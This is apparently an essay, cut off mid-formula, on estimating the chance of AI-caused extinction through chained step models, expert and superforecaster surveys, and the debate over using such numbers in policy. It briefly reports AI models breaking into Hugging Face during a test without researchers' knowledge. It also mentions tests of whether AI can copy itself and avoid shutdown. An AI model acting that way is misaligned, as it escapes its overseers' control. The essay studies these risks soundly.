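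A single chain also leaves out every other route to disaster. Someone without strong incentives might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, or a less sophisticated system might seek power. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for such cases. He does not count catastrophes in which people misuse an obedient AI. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each would give about a 14% chance of at least one catastrophe.

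An analyst could also build the chain from the steps needed for safety instead of the steps needed for disaster. Suppose that humanity stays safe only if six different safeguards all work, and each has a 90% chance of working. The chance that they all work is 53%, which leaves a 47% risk of disaster. The choice between the two chains can therefore matter more than the estimate for any one step. For AI, neither chain is obviously right, since a takeover would have to overcome many obstacles, but people would have to prevent it every time.

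Carlsmith also has doubts that would lower his estimate. His story feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects most such visions of the future turn out wrong. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

### How averaging turned 18.7% into 1.6%

Carlsmith gave each step a single probability, although nobody knows the right ones. Bates, a health economist, tried to include that uncertainty in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which he entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for essays that changed its estimates. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's steps, except that he assumed advanced AI had been invented, set no date for the catastrophe, and excluded cases where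 people deliberately told the AI to do something catastrophic. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. For each one, his spreadsheet picked one person's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers. Low answers affect the product much more than high ones. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, while changing it to 100% raises it only to 7.8%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results.

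The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. For 5,000 numbers, it is the 5,000th root of their product. Bates took the geometric mean of the odds, meaning the chance that the catastrophe happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and converted the result back into a probability. The ordinary average of the same simulations is just under 10%.

Critics objected that the geometric mean gives the wrong odds for a bet. Suppose a technology is equally likely to carry a 1% risk or a 49% risk of disaster. Among 200 such technologies, 100 would cause about one disaster and the other 100 would cause about 49, so about 25% would end in disaster. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 9%, and an insurer who set premiums on that basis would run out of money.

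Geometric means are easier to justify for combining several people's opinions about the same risk. If three forecasters say one in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000, their ordinary average is 3.7%, nearly all of which comes from the most worried forecaster. The geometric mean is about 1%, and it gives the other two much more influence. Bates's survey does record opinions, so his choice was not arbitrary. But he had already used geometric means to average the answers to each question, which is how he got 18.7%. The same 42 people's answers give 1.6%, just under 10% or 18.7%, depending on which kind of average the analyst uses at each step.

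Expected deaths should be calculated from the ordinary average across possible worlds, so 1.6% is too low as a summary of Bates's own simulations. He puts more weight on the spread of results than on that headline figure, which is useful because if the risk is probably tiny but might be enormous, finding out which is true could be worth more than refining the average. But his claim that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3% depends on whose estimates he uses. When he used only the experts' answers, or adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, just 35–40% of the simulations fell below that level.

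Bates lists two larger weaknesses himself. He used only Carlsmith's chain, because he found no other model with numbers for every step. He also drew each answer independently, although the answers may be connected. If building safe AI turns out to be easy, controlling a system that misbehaves may be easy too. Such links would produce more very low and very high results and raise the ordinary average.

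### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Sometimes the laws of physics seem to rule out a disaster. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the explosion might start a runaway nuclear reaction in the air. They calculated that the hot gas would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could replace it, and they were right.

In 1954, weapon designers at Los Alamos got a different calculation badly wrong, although they were experts in a hard science and knew the stakes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts that the designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of four to eight megatons of TNT. It released 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

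A safety report gives the probability of a disaster if its argument is sound. But the argument is either sound or flawed, and a disaster could happen in both cases, so the full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion (10⁻⁹), there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if it were. Then

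P(disaster) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The total risk is about a hundred times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues' own example assumes a one-in-a-thousand risk if the argument is flawed, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure.

Lowering the calculated probability of disaster hardly reduces the total risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told an Oxford conference that the probability of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, causing a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same chance of a flaw and the same risk if there is one, the total is still about 10⁻⁷.

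A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of the statistical results, though most were rounding or copying slips, which seldom overturn a conclusion. Physicists may be more careful than the average author, but nobody has shown that their error rate is close to one in a billion.

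### What happened with the colliders

Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, which opened in 2000, might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause equally violent collisions throughout the universe, and that the Moon and the stars have survived them. One analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3%.

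In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the reasoning. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. They corrected for this by using evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original figure.

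This history supports Ord and colleagues' warning that experts miss flaws, but it also shows a weakness in their method. Repairing a flawed safety argument may show that the experiment was safe all along. The probability of disaster given a flaw could be one in 1,000 or one in a trillion, and they concede that nobody has much idea what value to give it. They argue that this ignorance is a problem for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They would want an argument that it is that low before relying on it.

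Taken too far, this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do so, and that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause disaster. Colliders are different because physicists had described specific ways they might be dangerous. The distinction is sensible, but people can describe a way for almost any new technology to end the world, so someone still has to judge which descriptions deserve a calculation.

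Separate arguments for the same conclusion reduce the problem, because all of them would have to fail for the conclusion to be wrong. In a 2008 study, Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth. The first was that the holes would evaporate at once. If that were wrong, they should still keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar holes that the Earth survived. If that were wrong too, either the holes would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or similar holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

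The correction for flaws matters much less for Carlsmith's 5% estimate and could raise or lower it. It is most useful against anyone who claims to have proved that AI cannot threaten humanity. Someone who is 99% sure of such a proof, and who would put the risk at 5% if it failed, should still put the overall risk at 0.05% or more.

### Disasters that nobody has imagined

An analyst can estimate the probability of each step to a disaster only after someone has thought of that disaster. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, regard this as the main obstacle to calculating the risks of frontier AI. A drug regulator knows what liver damage looks like and needs only to learn how often a new drug causes it, but no one has yet identified some of the possible harms from AI.

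They propose that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes, including what causes them and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters would then estimate each story's probability and cost, and officials would combine the results. The teams would repeat the process regularly so that more disasters would be imagined before they happened. American terrorism insurance provides a precedent, since the government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

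The mathematics begins with a standard insurance formula:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here *N(t)* is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*, each *Z* is the loss from one of them, and *X(t)* is the total loss. If a type of accident happens once in 50 years on average and costs $10 billion each time, the expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst who counts only past events will assign a rate of zero to a disaster that has never happened.

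Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This seems wise, because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing will have trouble judging how likely it is. Detail makes a story easier to believe, even though each added condition can only make it less probable. Having to estimate the probability of a frightening story may therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

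The method suits large but limited disasters better than extinction. The formula requires a finite loss for each event. Underwriters know what it costs to rebuild a city or replace a power station, but the end of humanity has no market price. They also have no past claims from which to estimate how often people lose control of an AI system, so they would have to rely on their own judgement or ask someone who knows more about AI.

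## Estimating the probability by asking experts and forecasters

Most published probabilities of existential catastrophe are opinions. Researchers collect them from specialists in a particular danger or from superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The answers vary enormously, and much of the variation comes from whom researchers ask, how they word the question and how many deaths they count as a catastrophe.

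### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters the same questions and offered them money for changing each other's minds. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Between June and October, participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

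In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist who led the project explains that it defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, which is about 800 million people today. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive.

The organiser published the medians for all causes in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The medians for AI come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which quotes *The Economist*. The experts in the AI medians are AI specialists.

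| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

In percentage points, experts and superforecasters differed most about AI and least about nuclear war, but the ratios between their estimates were similar for these two risks. Experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did, and extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely (0.55% against 0.074%). People who gave a high figure for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how easily humanity could die out from any cause, rather than about AI.

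The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A reader of the announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers may be unusually open to unconventional ideas. This is a reasonable worry, but nobody tested it.

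Few participants changed their minds, and some blamed the format. One recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation, that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions where the answer could never embarrass them. If they had weighed the evidence impartially, their views should have moved closer together over four months. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which fits this explanation but also fits a sincere belief that the danger will come later.

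### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

The organisers could not reward participants for accurately forecasting extinction by 2100, because most participants will be dead by then and extinction would leave no one to pay. They instead offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and also accurately predicted what other participants would forecast.

Suppose an expert thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction but expects the median superforecaster to say 0.5%. She can report both numbers, so holding an unusual view doesn't reduce her bonus, though being right about extinction doesn't increase it. The hope is that people who understand others' reasoning well enough to predict their answers will also have better judgement about the danger, and the organisers were testing whether they do.

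Karger and colleagues found that the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, and that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is weak evidence that the most worried participants are wrong, because many people assume that others think roughly as they do. Anyone who assumes this will predict the median view well only if their own view is near it, whichever view is correct.

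### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public.

Both groups also underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned in 2022 to the results AI systems later achieved. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

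| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one. But they are far from independent, because the same general advance in language models led to all of them, so together they are probably not much stronger evidence than a single result would be.

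Participants expected too much from green technologies, however. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

The people who did best on these questions disagreed about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of any long-range risk. Experts predicted the benchmark results better than the superforecasters did, but someone can correctly predict that AI will improve quickly and still misjudge how dangerous it is. However, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when asked to assume that human-level AI would arrive by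 2070. That AI did better on the benchmarks than they expected is therefore a reason to raise their 0.38% estimate, though it doesn't show by how much.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Both rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Applied to human extinction, they would predict survival every year, even in the year extinction occurred. The median of many people's forecasts did better than individual forecasts, which is a good reason to give a group's figure more weight than one famous researcher's.

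The next large set of forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is the probability that Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which experts put at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

### Why two groups could not agree about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more discussion. It later published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism community recommended the worried participants. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

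The experts and forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition leaves out a future in which billions of people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to machines.

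The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, a reason that did not come from the sceptics' arguments.

The groups don't seem to have disagreed because they misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. They also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically valuable mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the sceptics expected AI to take much longer to become far more capable than people in every field. They also thought that it would less often develop goals that could lead to extinction,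 that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond better to the danger. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population or extremely low well-being. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Because both the period and the outcomes changed, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the original disagreement was about timing.

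The organisers also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's forecasts for 2100. A worried participant at 25% might say that a certain event has a 20% chance of happening, that she would drop to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Her present estimate has to be the average of the two:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would worry them more than theory had. Worried participants would be reassured if years passed without one. Even so, the answer should close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

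Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from different starting points. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, so they would give little weight to a calculation like Carlsmith's. The worried group started from the observation that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both observations are true, and four more years of benchmark results won't show which is the better guide to machines more capable than people.

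The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is not evidence of how divided experts are in general. The project is more useful for its account of their reasons, and for its finding that many sceptics thought the risk was worryingly high even at their own low estimates.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first results, and *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported the second. The latest survey dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

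| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5%, or 10% in one version of the question |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% |

The final figure comes from the Czech outlet SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, which also gives a mean of 18%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed 1,321 answers to the general extinction question in the 2023 survey and found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median therefore doubled in just over a year, but the smaller rise in the mean suggests that researchers' worry grew by less than that. People like round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. Neither median shows how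 widely the answers varied, and the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reached 18,459 working email addresses and had a response rate of 15%. In the latest survey, about a tenth of the researchers contacted responded.

Researchers who worry about extinction may be more willing to answer questions about it. About 40% of respondents to *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In an online discussion of the survey, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. In that case, the true share would be about 18%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2025) found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This eases concern about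 bias in the characteristics they could compare, but nobody knows how worried the non-respondents were.

Small groups of volunteers are much less representative. In 2026 Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania reports that one, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and another, Neel Nanda, at 10% or more. Palisade found people through its own contacts and acknowledges that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The interviewees' knowledge of the companies is valuable, but an average of their estimates would mean little.

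### What a change of wording can do

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the AI Impacts survey questions encourage people to take extinction seriously. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question produced similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% in three and 10% in one. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular wording. But all four versions mention extinction, so comparing them can't show how people would answer if the question didn't mention it.

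The version with the 10% median asked only about catastrophes in which humans fail to control advanced AI. The general question also covered those catastrophes, so the probability it asked about can't be lower. Different researchers answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the pattern suggests that naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

The same survey contains an even larger inconsistency. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance to automating every occupation until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should not be 69 years after the first. Researchers this inconsistent about their own subject probably don't have precise beliefs about extinction either.

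The format of the answer can matter even more. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people who stated the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. Many people may avoid numbers below 1% when asked for a percentage, while odds remind them of lotteries. The odds version also seems to have included examples of very unlikely events, which could account for much of the difference. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought tournament participants would be less affected, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is probably true, but even a thousandfold effect, a thousandth of the public's, would turn 3% into 0.003%.

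Asking AI systems for estimates doesn't avoid these problems. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' answers. But 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating an average of what people had written, so their agreement adds almost no independent evidence.

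### Recent panels and their thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A single best guess therefore leaves out much of what an expert thinks might happen.

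In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of the news agency's coverage, gives the medians. The tournament used almost the same threshold, so the results are comparable.

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
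|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' lower figures for 2050 and 2100 don't show that they became less worried, because the panel recruited different people and the tournament had drawn heavily on effective altruists. More strikingly, the superforecasters' estimate for 2030 was ten times higher in 2026, although little more than half as much time remained. Both groups roughly doubled their estimates when asked to assume rapid progress in AI.

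These forecasts date from the spring. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had, without its researchers' knowledge, broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, according to Insider.gr. Sceptics in the 2023 project had said that this sort of real-world evidence would shift their views, so later estimates may be higher.

The panel may still be underestimating the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, forecasters predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The starting point on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. By 8 May, METR had measured a new Anthropic model at almost 3.4 hours.

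Reports of the panel's results also need careful reading. One question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average expert answered 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it, according to a reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two are different because a forecaster could be certain of rapid progress and still expect only 23% of the panel to describe it that way.

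Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher numbers. In late 2025, they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each of the 272 participants rated those within their expertise. They estimated that if governments and companies carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which is about 70 times the expert panel's estimate for the same year.

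Most of that difference probably comes from how each source defines a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted anything that caused more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina would have met the financial threshold. The panel's threshold is more than 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high estimates can raise, while the panel's figures are medians.

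Treating the 18 risks as independent would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this, because the risks are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, so an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a misuse of AI for weapons.

The participants expected "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions to lower the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities to 12%, and the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues unintended goals to 9%, down from about 17%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't specify the precautions, so one expert may have pictured a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing law.

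## Whether these probabilities should guide policy

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction run from well under 1% to 10% or more, and nobody can prove any of them wrong. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore these estimates. Others answer that every government relies on some estimate, even if no official writes it down.

### The case for ignoring the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a government restricting what people may do needs reasons that those people can examine. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence rather than accept the number on its own. Such reasons matter especially when a restriction burdens only some people. A ban on releasing AI models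 openly, for example, would mainly hurt the people and companies who benefit from open models. Narayanan and Kapoor take it as a principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

A forecaster might justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, known as a reference class. Insurers predict a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the prediction by 20%. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or would lose control of it.

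A forecaster could also calculate a risk from a tested theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often a very large one should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. But AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them, and no tested theory predicts either.

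That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections doesn't show skill at predicting something completely different, and that a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does too, except when it is below 1%, when they say 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first would score better. Under another common scoring rule, it would take about a trillion.

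This overstates the problem. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the first rule, because their scores would differ only on the unlikely events. Anyone can also check the 1% forecasts separately. If 300 unrelated events each had a 1% chance, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened, so a forecaster who gives 1% to hundreds of one-in-a-million events will soon look unreliable. But the first objection stands, because nobody can test whether someone who does well on hundreds of unlikely elections and epidemics would also do well on human extinction.

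Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use these forecasts to justify restricting AI development. They do not object to forecasts of AI's test scores or its effects on jobs, which people can check.

They have since restated the argument in two papers published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) adds that officials don't know the consequences of their policies either, and sometimes don't even know whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. It also calls catastrophe from AI with unintended goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) calls a measure extraordinary if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government.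 It argues that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. This position is more moderate because it allows that a precaution can sometimes be justified.

### Two replies

Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give a number still have beliefs about the risk, and express them in words that hide disagreement. "Negligible" could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show how differently people interpret the same number. But if she had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known how likely she thought doom was.

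Numerical forecasts also let readers see whether people change their minds as evidence arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. Because the answer came within weeks, the forecasters could be judged on their accuracy. A critic will never find out whether a forecast of extinction by 2100 was right, and can only judge whether the forecaster is consistent, for example by asking why the figure didn't move after an alarming event.

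The second reply is that not knowing the probability is no reason to do nothing. A government that declines to act for that reason behaves exactly as it would if it knew the risk was too small to justify action. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress in AI, calls it paradoxical to treat great uncertainty as certainty that all is well. It gives the example of early March 2020, when some people thought a Covid-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about, partly because nobody had proved that the virus would spread as well in other countries as it had in China.

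One example proves little, since the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet came to nothing and the history of nuclear power includes expensive mistakes in the other direction. The group makes a better point about the word "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear war as their example of a risk that isn't speculative, yet forecasters disagree about that too. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two teams of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the annual risk of dying in one. Hardly anyone thinks governments should ignore nuclear war until forecasters agree, even so.

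Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two sides don't bear the same burden of proof, because only one of them wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible rule for a government, but it doesn't help estimate how large the risk is. They also fail their own test when they predict that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. They have arguments for this, as people who predict catastrophe do, but no reference class, tested theory or record of similar predictions.

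### Imprecise, biased or illegitimate

Critics of the estimates often run together three complaints: that the numbers are imprecise, that they are biased, and that they can't justify coercion.

Estimates can be very imprecise even where there is plenty of data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends the trend in over 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone, and gets a three-in-a-billion chance over the next 50 years. The post advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The trend has held across a thousandfold range of death tolls and would have to hold across a further ten-millionfold range. If it curved down slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower. But an imprecise estimate is not necessarily too high, and the imprecision matters only if values within the range would lead to different decisions.

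Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect these probabilities to be biased upward. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk, and later forecasters may just adjust the medians that earlier ones published. According to titotal, people also exaggerate risks when they try not to sound overconfident. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might give a 5% chance of an enormous eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, but the scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, which is 700 times lower.

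People can also underestimate probabilities. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination. People may also avoid frightening evidence or assume that the future will resemble the present. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons for underestimation, because they think those who want restrictions must prove their case. A government therefore can't use their list to decide whether to lower the estimates, let alone by how much.

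The complaint about coercion would remain even if the numbers were precise and unbiased. A perfect forecaster who couldn't explain her method would give citizens no reasoning to examine. But the complaint has less force against a research budget than against a ban, and taken strictly it would rule out too much, including many tax and drug laws that democracies pass even though reasonable people reject the beliefs behind them. If a legislature hears the evidence on AI, debates it in public and votes for a restriction, it has justified the restriction in the usual way, even if many citizens find its reasons weak.

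### Deciding without one agreed number

A government may only need to know whether the probability of a catastrophe is high enough to make a particular measure worth its cost, not the probability itself.

Suppose that a measure costs everyone 1% of income for ten years, or a tenth of a year's income in total, and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction. Suppose also, as in Jones's spending model, that the rest of a person's life is worth about 180 times what they consume in a year. If we ignore discounting and treat income and consumption as equal, the measure breaks even when

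p × f × V = c

where *p* is the probability of extinction without the measure, *f* is the fraction of the risk that it removes, *V* is the value of a life and *c* is the cost, both in years of income. The break-even probability is therefore

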